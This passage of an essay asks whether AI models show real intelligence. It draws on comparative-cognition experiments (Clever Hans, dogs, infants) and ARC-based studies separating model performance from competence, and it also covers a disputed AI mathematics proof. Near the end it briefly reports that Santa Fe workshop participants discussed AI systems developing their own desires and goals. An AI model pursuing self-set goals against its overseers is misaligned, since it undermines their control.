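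The proof is weaker evidence of breadth, because mathematics is only one field, and one where AI companies compete hard. Thousands of agents also fit poorly with Chen's comparison between a model and an individual human. The proof's originality is disputed too. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of copying the unusual approach that he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had spent months developing, while OpenAI denies having had any access to their work. If Buckmaster is right, the model deserves less credit for the idea, though turning it into a proof was still remarkable.

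Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. They object that companies use such problems as a benchmark, although solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it until students could learn it from a textbook. An AI company can announce a solution without the new insight or the years of discussion and simplification.

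The medallists are in effect describing a loss of construct validity. Solving famous problems measured progress in understanding as long as people solved them, much as passing the bar exam indicates wider legal ability in people. This supports the critics' warning that a success may not mean the same thing when a machine achieves it. But the medallists worry about what people will understand, and they don't say that the models understand nothing. They even write of "AI-conceived ideas", which they fear will never become fully alive unless mathematicians develop them.

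Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* reports that OpenAI's paper runs to 166 pages and contains little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the medallists, compares such results to being airdropped onto the summit of Mount Everest instead of climbing it. The missing explanation is only weak evidence about the model, since a company in a hurry may not have asked for one. Mathematicians could learn more by questioning the model as they would a doctoral candidate, asking which steps are essential, what fails if one assumption changes, and whether the method works for a related equation. Good answers to unrehearsed questions would be evidence of understanding that most of the critics ought to accept.

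Some mathematicians also dispute the medallists' view of understanding. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the standard has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. If mathematicians accept it as knowledge, they can't require that one mind, human or artificial, grasp a whole proof. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, denies that understanding is everyone's main goal. He writes that while some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, others want understanding because it helps them solve problems.

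Timothy Gowers also leads a group at Cambridge that tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. Language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights, which has removed one of the main reasons for its work. As Block argued, similar results can come from different processes. Chen and colleagues can accept this because they never required a machine to think as people do. It is harder for Maudlin, who requires some similarity and would have to say which features of human mathematical thought a machine needs before its proofs count as signs of intelligence.

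## Comparative cognition: experiments on animals, infants and machines

Animals and infants can't explain how they reached an answer, so the psychologists who study them must use experiments to find out. Researchers in comparative cognition, which compares the minds of different species, have run such experiments for more than a century. Some researchers now apply the same methods to machines. They test one ability at a time and don't have to decide beforehand what general intelligence is.

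### The Santa Fe working group

From 31 March to 2 April 2026, Mitchell and the neuroscientist John Krakauer (not David Krakauer, who studied the general factor in AI models) convened a working group at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, with participants from neuroscience, psychology, philosophy and AI. According to the institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), the group asked whether AI companies' proposed definitions of AGI were coherent and how far they overlapped with the way cognitive scientists think about intelligence.

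The institute's article covers the questions more than the answers. Mitchell said that cognitive scientists think of intelligence as "much broader than just solving tasks". John Krakauer objected to the companies' story that AI will match the human innovation that produced antibiotics and *Middlemarch*. He argued that open-ended activities driven by curiosity are hard to reduce to solving set tasks. The participants disagreed on some points, but by Mitchell's account they agreed that discussions of AGI often rest on an idea of intelligence that isn't necessarily central for researchers who study humans and animals.

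This conclusion is mild, since two groups can focus on different things without either being confused. The group didn't say whether the companies' definitions are coherent. It planned a position paper, which doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

### How the method works

A comparative psychologist usually picks one capacity, such as counting or making analogies, and devises a task that seems to require it. If the subject succeeds, the psychologist lists ways it could have succeeded without that capacity, then changes the task until the rival explanations predict different results.

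Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture, gives the example of a 2023 study in which the language model GPT-3 was reported to equal or beat people on most of a set of analogy tests. In one kind of question, the solver must work out what *pqrs* should change to if *abc* changes to *abd*, and the answer is *pqrt*. A solver that gets this right might have grasped the general idea of replacing the last letter with its successor, or it might depend on having seen the alphabet in its usual order many times.

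Martha Lewis and Mitchell separated the two explanations by making up new alphabets. If *t* and *w* swap places, for instance, the letter after *s* is *w*, and the answer becomes *pqrw*. A solver that has the general idea should still get this right. People did about as well on these questions as on the originals, while the GPT models of the time did substantially worse.

### Clever Hans

The best-known case is Hans, a horse in Germany who answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and name the composer of a piece of music. Observers first suspected that his trainer was signalling the answers, but Hans also succeeded when the trainer was away. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

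Removing the trainer ruled out cues from him, but other questioners might still be giving the answers away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst therefore varied what the questioner knew and what Hans could see. Neither should have mattered if Hans could calculate, but he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer and when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that Hans stopped tapping when he saw slight changes in the questioner's expression. Questioners made these changes unknowingly, and Pfungst couldn't suppress his own even when he tried.

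Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to unintentional cues from his questioners. He would have scored very well on an arithmetic benchmark as long as the person reading out the questions knew the answers, and harder questions wouldn't have revealed that he couldn't do arithmetic. This is why Mitchell thinks AI needs more rigorous methods of evaluation rather than ever harder benchmarks.

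### Morgan's canon

Pfungst's explanation fits a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had published in 1894. Morgan's canon holds that one should not attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Morgan had watched his terrier, Tony, gradually learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head, after first lifting it by accident. A passer-by who saw only the finished trick might have thought that Tony understood latches.

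Morgan's canon places the burden of proof on whoever claims the more sophisticated mental ability, which is useful when people are inclined to attribute minds too readily. But it can't show that the simpler explanation is true. Pfungst needed experiments to show that, and a psychologist who relied on the canon alone could easily underestimate an animal.

Morgan's canon is harder to apply to machines than to animals because it assumes a ranking of faculties from low to high. Reading a face is plausibly easier than arithmetic for a horse, but a pocket calculator can do arithmetic and cannot read faces. With a language model, it is unclear whether storing millions of worked examples or learning one general rule counts as the lower explanation. It is safer to treat both as hypotheses and look for a task on which they predict different answers.

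### Dogs and hidden objects

Experimenters can also miss an ability that an animal has. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives the example of dogs' object permanence, their ability to keep track of an object after it goes out of sight.

In the usual test, the experimenter puts a reward in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog that the container is empty. A dog that has followed these events should look behind the screen. Dogs don't reliably look there, and early researchers concluded that dogs couldn't track a hidden object's movements.

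However, the container itself may attract the dog's attention, so the dog follows it and forgets about the reward. Experimenters can distinguish between the two explanations by using the container in an easier task, in which dogs can see where the reward goes. If dogs fail the usual test only because they can't track things they don't see, the container should make no difference in the easier task. Corsin Müller and colleagues reported in 2014 that it made dogs do worse. Voudouris and colleagues write that later studies with several independent measures suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

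### Infants and helpers

The third case took longer, and its outcome is less favorable to the original finding. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants, some only six months old, a puppet play with wooden shapes that had eyes. A circle tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. In one scene a triangle pushed it to the top, and in another a square pushed it to the bottom. When the infants could then reach for either shape, almost all of them chose the triangle, which had helped the circle.

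The researchers ran control experiments to test rival explanations. For example, they checked whether infants simply preferred upward movement, and found no clear preference. They concluded that infants judge others by how they behave towards third parties.

In 2012, Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed something else in the play. When the circle reached the top with the triangle's help, it bounced up and down, but it never bounced in the scene with the square. Infants might have liked the bouncing, so Scarf's team moved it around:

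| When the circle bounces | Prediction if infants like helpers | Prediction if infants like bouncing | What infants chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the top, after being helped | helper | helper | helper |
| At the bottom, after being pushed down | helper | hinderer | hinderer |
| In both scenes | helper | no preference | no preference |

The original experiment corresponds to the first row, in which both explanations predict the same result. The other two rows favour bouncing.

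Hamlin replied in 2015 with experiments suggesting that small differences in Scarf's puppet play might have kept infants from seeing that the circle was trying to climb, and so from recognising the help. A group of 37 laboratories then repeated the original study with many more infants and reported in 2024 that they found no significant difference between choices of the helper and the hinderer. Mitchell, who recounts this history, calls this a strong negative result for the original hypothesis. It doesn't show that the bouncing caused the 2007 result, or that infants are indifferent to helping in every setting.

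Seventeen years of work by several teams greatly weakened one claim about infants. Most claims about what AI models understand have received far less scrutiny.

### Performance and competence

In all three cases, the psychologists had to distinguish performance, which is what a subject does on one occasion, from competence, which is the underlying capacity. Hans performed well on arithmetic problems but could not do arithmetic. Dogs seem able to track hidden objects, but the container made them perform poorly.

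Jean Piaget's work on infants led to a similar dispute. He saw that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and inferred that they don't know it still exists. Many later psychologists think the babies do know this, but forget what they were about to do or can't yet coordinate the movements needed to uncover the toy. The 1985 drawbridge experiment avoided both problems by requiring the infants only to look.

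Machines, too, can do badly because of a test's form. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank reported in 2024 that some fairly small language models assigned higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, yet did badly when asked which sentence was grammatical. The models had learned the distinction, but the form of the question caused them to fail. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of sums with large numbers, which language models used to do badly, partly because they receive a long number in irregular chunks of digits. Their results improved greatly when researchers reduced that problem.

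A fair test therefore removes demands that are unrelated to the capacity in question, or makes them equal for everyone. This is difficult because people can disagree about which demands are irrelevant, as in the dispute over letter strings. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who had published the original results, replied that a made-up alphabet also requires careful counting of positions, which language models did badly. They reported that GPT-4 could solve such problems when it could run code. Allowing code is fair if the test is meant to measure analogy, since counting is then irrelevant, but the failures still count if it is meant to measure the ability to apply a simple rule to unfamiliar material without help.

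### Whether models find the intended rule

Mitchell's group has applied the distinction to puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler tasks built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They asked three models for the output grid and the rule in words, then sorted the rules by whether they captured the intended concept, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or didn't fit them. They compared the results with answers people had given in an earlier study.

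In one task, the intended rule was to remove only the top and bottom objects, and a person wrote roughly that. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each shape's colour, and removing the first two. This rule fit the examples, but the numbers are only labels, and it gave a wrong answer on the test grid. In another task, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the rarest numbers in order and chose the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

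The table shows results for models that received the grids as text and could run code. The last three columns divide up the correct answers.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended or wrong rule | Rule missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 27.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 18.6% | 1.1% |
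| People (shown pictures) | 73% | 74.0% | 7.3% | 18.8% |

o3 did slightly better than people when only the answer grids were scored. But more than a quarter of its correct answers came with a rule that did not capture the intended abstraction, compared with 7% of people's. Beger's team concludes that accuracy can substantially overestimate a model's competence at humanlike abstraction.

The comparison with people is weaker than these two figures suggest, because nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing or unclear. Multiplying the columns gives a fairer range, in which people were probably ahead, but perhaps not by much. o3 produced both a correct grid and an intended rule on about 55% of the tasks. People did so on 54% to 68% of them, depending on how many of the unclassified rules were intended ones.

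A model may also state a rule that it didn't use. Beger's team found that the stated rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases it checked, but a rule can match a grid that the model produced in another way.

The pattern reversed when the models received the grids as images. Accuracy fell to 29.2% for o3, although the model stated an intended rule on 40.0% of the tasks. Gemini produced the correct grid on 5.8% of the tasks and an intended rule on 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid, so they could recognise the rule and still draw the wrong answer. Accuracy underestimated their competence here, much as the container hid the dogs' ability.

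### A control for the number code

Prompted by the rules based on colour numbers, Beger's team replaced the ten digits with ten symbols, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, and gave GPT-5.2 the otherwise identical public evaluation tasks from the first two ARC tests. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The team takes this as a sign that models have adapted to the usual number code by training on ARC puzzles. This fits the earlier observation that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colours without being given them.

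A comparative psychologist would want one more control that keeps the digits but shuffles them, so that 3 stands for red and 2 for green. If the models have learned which digit normally stands for which color, shuffling should lower their scores. Alternatively, language models may split rows of punctuation into chunks less regularly than rows of digits, which would make the grids harder for them to read. If that is the problem, shuffling the digits should make little difference. Beger's team describes its experiment as preliminary and doesn't report this variation.

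### Five uses of one rule

A person who has learned a rule can usually do more with it than apply it forwards. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested this with the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. For each task, a model had to do five things besides solving the puzzle:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it;
- make up a new pair that does;
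- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

On the ordinary puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84% to 89%, and two Chinese models, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5, scored 72.9% and 63.4%. The share of tasks on which a model passed all five extra tests was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than its ordinary score. Kimi overtook MiniMax on this measure, passing all five on 38.6% of the tasks compared with MiniMax's 20.6%.

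Some of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model that passed each extra test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five on only 44% of the tasks (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). Beger, Yi and Mitchell therefore compared using different tests with repeating the same one, on 20 tasks where GPT-5.4 had previously passed every test. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five repeats of a single test. The different tests exposed more failures, but most of these look like ordinary unreliability, which repeating one kind of test would also have revealed.

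The paper's most striking claim is that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another test, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time. A correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, so this figure is weak evidence for the claim. The errors themselves are better evidence, since a model that could write the program evidently had the means to avoid them. Even so, each test took place in a fresh session, so the model had to work out the rule again from the examples, whereas a person who had found the rule would remember it for the next question.

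No model passed all five tests on more than 8% of the 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand. The researchers had checked that at least one colleague could solve each puzzle, but they didn't give people the five extra tests, so nobody knows how far 8% is below human performance. Neither study by Mitchell's group includes GPT-6 Astra or any later model.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine how a model represents a puzzle if its internal settings are public. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new tasks for ConceptARC's 16 concepts, and used it to make 1,600 tasks with ten test grids each. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved about 63% of the test grids, but each model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the tasks.

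That result is what one would expect if the model had really found some of the rules and missed others, even though it sounds like a poor grasp of them. If the model had a 63% chance on every grid regardless of the task, it would solve all ten grids only about 1% of the time (0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). A figure anywhere near 24% means that its successes cluster in particular tasks.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations formed clear groups, mostly based on the operation a task required, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object. Tasks that involved moving something fell into the same group even when their rules and settings were quite different. The groups did not match the concepts the designers had in mind, such as "inside and outside". The models had formed general categories, which is evidence against the view that they only memorise surface patterns.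 The mismatch with the designers' concepts also shows that naming an ability after what a test was designed to measure can be misleading.

### Whether cognitive science does without a definition

The Santa Fe Institute's article says that cognitive science avoids an overarching definition of intelligence and prefers comparative experiments. This describes one tradition fairly well, but psychologists who study differences between people have defined and measured general intelligence since Spearman. The article adds that researchers now disfavour measures such as IQ because they cover only a small part of natural ability. Many psychologists would dispute that, given how well such measures predict success at school and work.

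Some researchers have looked for g in animals. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five different learning tasks and found that a single factor accounted for 38% of the variance. A single factor would account for at least 20% even if the tasks were unrelated, so the result implies an average correlation of only about 0.2, less than half the usual human figure. Judith Burkart and colleagues reviewed such studies in 2017 and judged them consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but warned that researchers still had to show that the factor represents intelligence. Differences in timidity could produce the same correlations, because a frightened mouse may do badly on every task. Telling fear from intelligence takes the kind of control experiment that comparative psychologists use, so researchers need both methods.

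Biologists have also proposed definitions of intelligence. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) start from a phrase attributed to the psychologist William James, which defines intelligence as a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it. For example, a thirsty person can open a fridge, ask a waiter or, if stranded on an island, light a fire to attract a ship. Pezzulo and Levin also apply the definition to very simple living things. Tadpoles with eyes grafted onto their tails, for instance, can learn from what those eyes see, although the eyes have no direct connection to the brain. The definition resembles Legg and Hutter's but stresses finding new means rather than collecting rewards.

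Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute also still hope for a general account of intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) describes a workshop there at which speakers from different fields explained what they meant by intelligence, to develop a taxonomy. In the institute's *Investigating the nature of intelligence* (2024), John Krakauer hopes that research on many kinds of intelligent behaviour will yield "some sort of general set of principles".

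An experimenter can find out whether dogs track hidden objects without defining intelligence, just as a doctor can treat a broken leg without defining health. But the experimenter does need a definition of object permanence clear enough to establish which results would count against dogs having it. People need a definition of intelligence only when they want to combine the results and call one species or machine more intelligent than another, as those who announce the arrival of AGI want to do.

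### What benchmarks mostly leave out

Cognitive scientists also study abilities that rarely appear in AI benchmarks, such as learning from others. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a box, and included a useless step, poking a stick into the top. When the box was transparent and they could see that the step was useless, the chimpanzees left it out, but the children still copied it.

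A test that counted actions, as ARC-AGI-3 does, would rank the chimpanzees higher. Yet many researchers think faithful copying helps people pass on techniques whose purpose a learner can't see, such as the steps that remove poison from a plant. If they are right, testing one individual alone on one puzzle makes an important part of human intelligence look like a weakness.

Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson reported in 2015 that eleven-month-olds who had seen a toy apparently pass through a wall explored that toy more than others and tended to bang it on a surface. Infants who had seen a toy apparently float tended to drop it. Both groups seemed to be testing what had surprised them. ARC-AGI-3 requires players to explore, but it deducts points for every action beyond the human baseline, so a player who investigates something odd merely out of curiosity gets a lower score.

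Benchmarks also supply the goal, or at least fix one for the player to discover. Pezzulo and Levin extend James's definition because living things can set themselves new goals and find new problems to solve. John Krakauer's remark about art and science makes a similar point. Mathematical results from 2026 have weakened any claim that machines can't do original science, but people had singled out the Navier–Stokes problem long before. Choosing which problems deserve attention is a different ability, and it has no answer key. One reason not to require this ability of an AGI is safety. The participants at Santa Fe discussed the speculative threat that AI systems might develop their own desires and goals.

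Most definitions of AGI deliberately exclude the physical world, but some researchers simulate it in their tests. The Animal-AI Testbed, for example, gives programs tasks from animal research in a three-dimensional simulated world. *CheeseBench* (2026) gives language models versions of published rodent experiments, with no task-specific instructions and only a numerical reward as feedback. This puts the models in a position more like that of a rat, which has to discover what the experimenter wants. But a model that reads about a maze still doesn't have to keep its balance or find its way by smell.

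A definition that leaves these abilities out can still be coherent. A company may reasonably decide that curiosity is a motive and not an ability, or that it wants machines only for office work. But it can't then infer from success on its tests that machines will do everything human intelligence does.

### Objections to the approach

Comparative research is slow. The dispute over infants and helpers lasted seventeen years, while a leading AI model may be out of date within months. Mitchell's group published its first results on o3 in 2025, and by late 2026 few people needed to know how o3 solved puzzles. Mitchell defends slow research in an interview with Nordell in *Who We Are To Each Other*. She says conference deadlines every few months encourage people to ask whether their model beats all others on a benchmark, and leave little time to ask what such a result would mean.

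A more practical reply is that the experiments remain useful after the models are replaced. Once researchers have designed a good control, they can run it on each new model in an afternoon. They can also test a machine thousands of times without it remembering earlier trials, which is impossible with an infant. *CogGym* (2026) converts published psychology experiments into a common format, and its first release tests 50 language models on 258 experiments on common-sense reasoning. In experiments that used text, the best model's answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's answers, while answers from one half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's. Larger and newer models matched people's answers more closely, but they improved more slowly here than in mathematics and programming.

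Automation speeds up the running of experiments more than the invention of them. Somebody still had to notice that the circle bounced.

Comparative research also offers no threshold for AGI. Knowing that a model recognises "inside" better than "same and different" would do little to help a judge decide whether a company has achieved it. The approach's defenders can reply that the law often manages without a general verdict. Driver licensing authorities, for example, test whether people can steer, brake and read signs, but don't assess their general intelligence. A regulator could likewise require evidence of particular capacities for particular uses. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) makes a related proposal for judging how well artificial systems register and use information. It recommends a profile rather than a single human-level scale, because even a crow and an octopus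 face such different demands that one fixed test wouldn't suit both. This reply works for regulation, but it doesn't help parties who have already signed a contract that depends on when AGI is achieved.

The most serious objection is that the approach can itself take humans as the standard, though nobody has shown that general intelligence has to be humanlike. Mitchell's group calls a rule "intended" if it matches what a human designer had in mind, so a model that finds a different but valid pattern gets less credit. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human-level performance, which means getting as many answers right as people do, from humanlike performance, which means showing similar errors and doubts. A calculator, for example, is far above human level at arithmetic but is not humanlike.

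Beger's team doesn't call the unintended rules incorrect, and it agrees that unhumanlike reasoning can be an advantage, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences. Its better defence is that some of the rules work only while irrelevant details stay the same. A rule based on colour numbers fails when someone renumbers the colours, and researchers can check this without asking whether a person would have thought of the rule. To avoid using humans as the measure, they can therefore test how far a rule carries over to new cases instead of how closely it resembles a human one.

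Benchmarks also have this fault, and they often measure people less carefully. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to answer questions from nine AI benchmarks on matters such as irony, morality and social situations. On average, people's answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time. On a test of recognising supportive remarks, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model with a perfect score on that test would agree with the test's designers but disagree with most other people.
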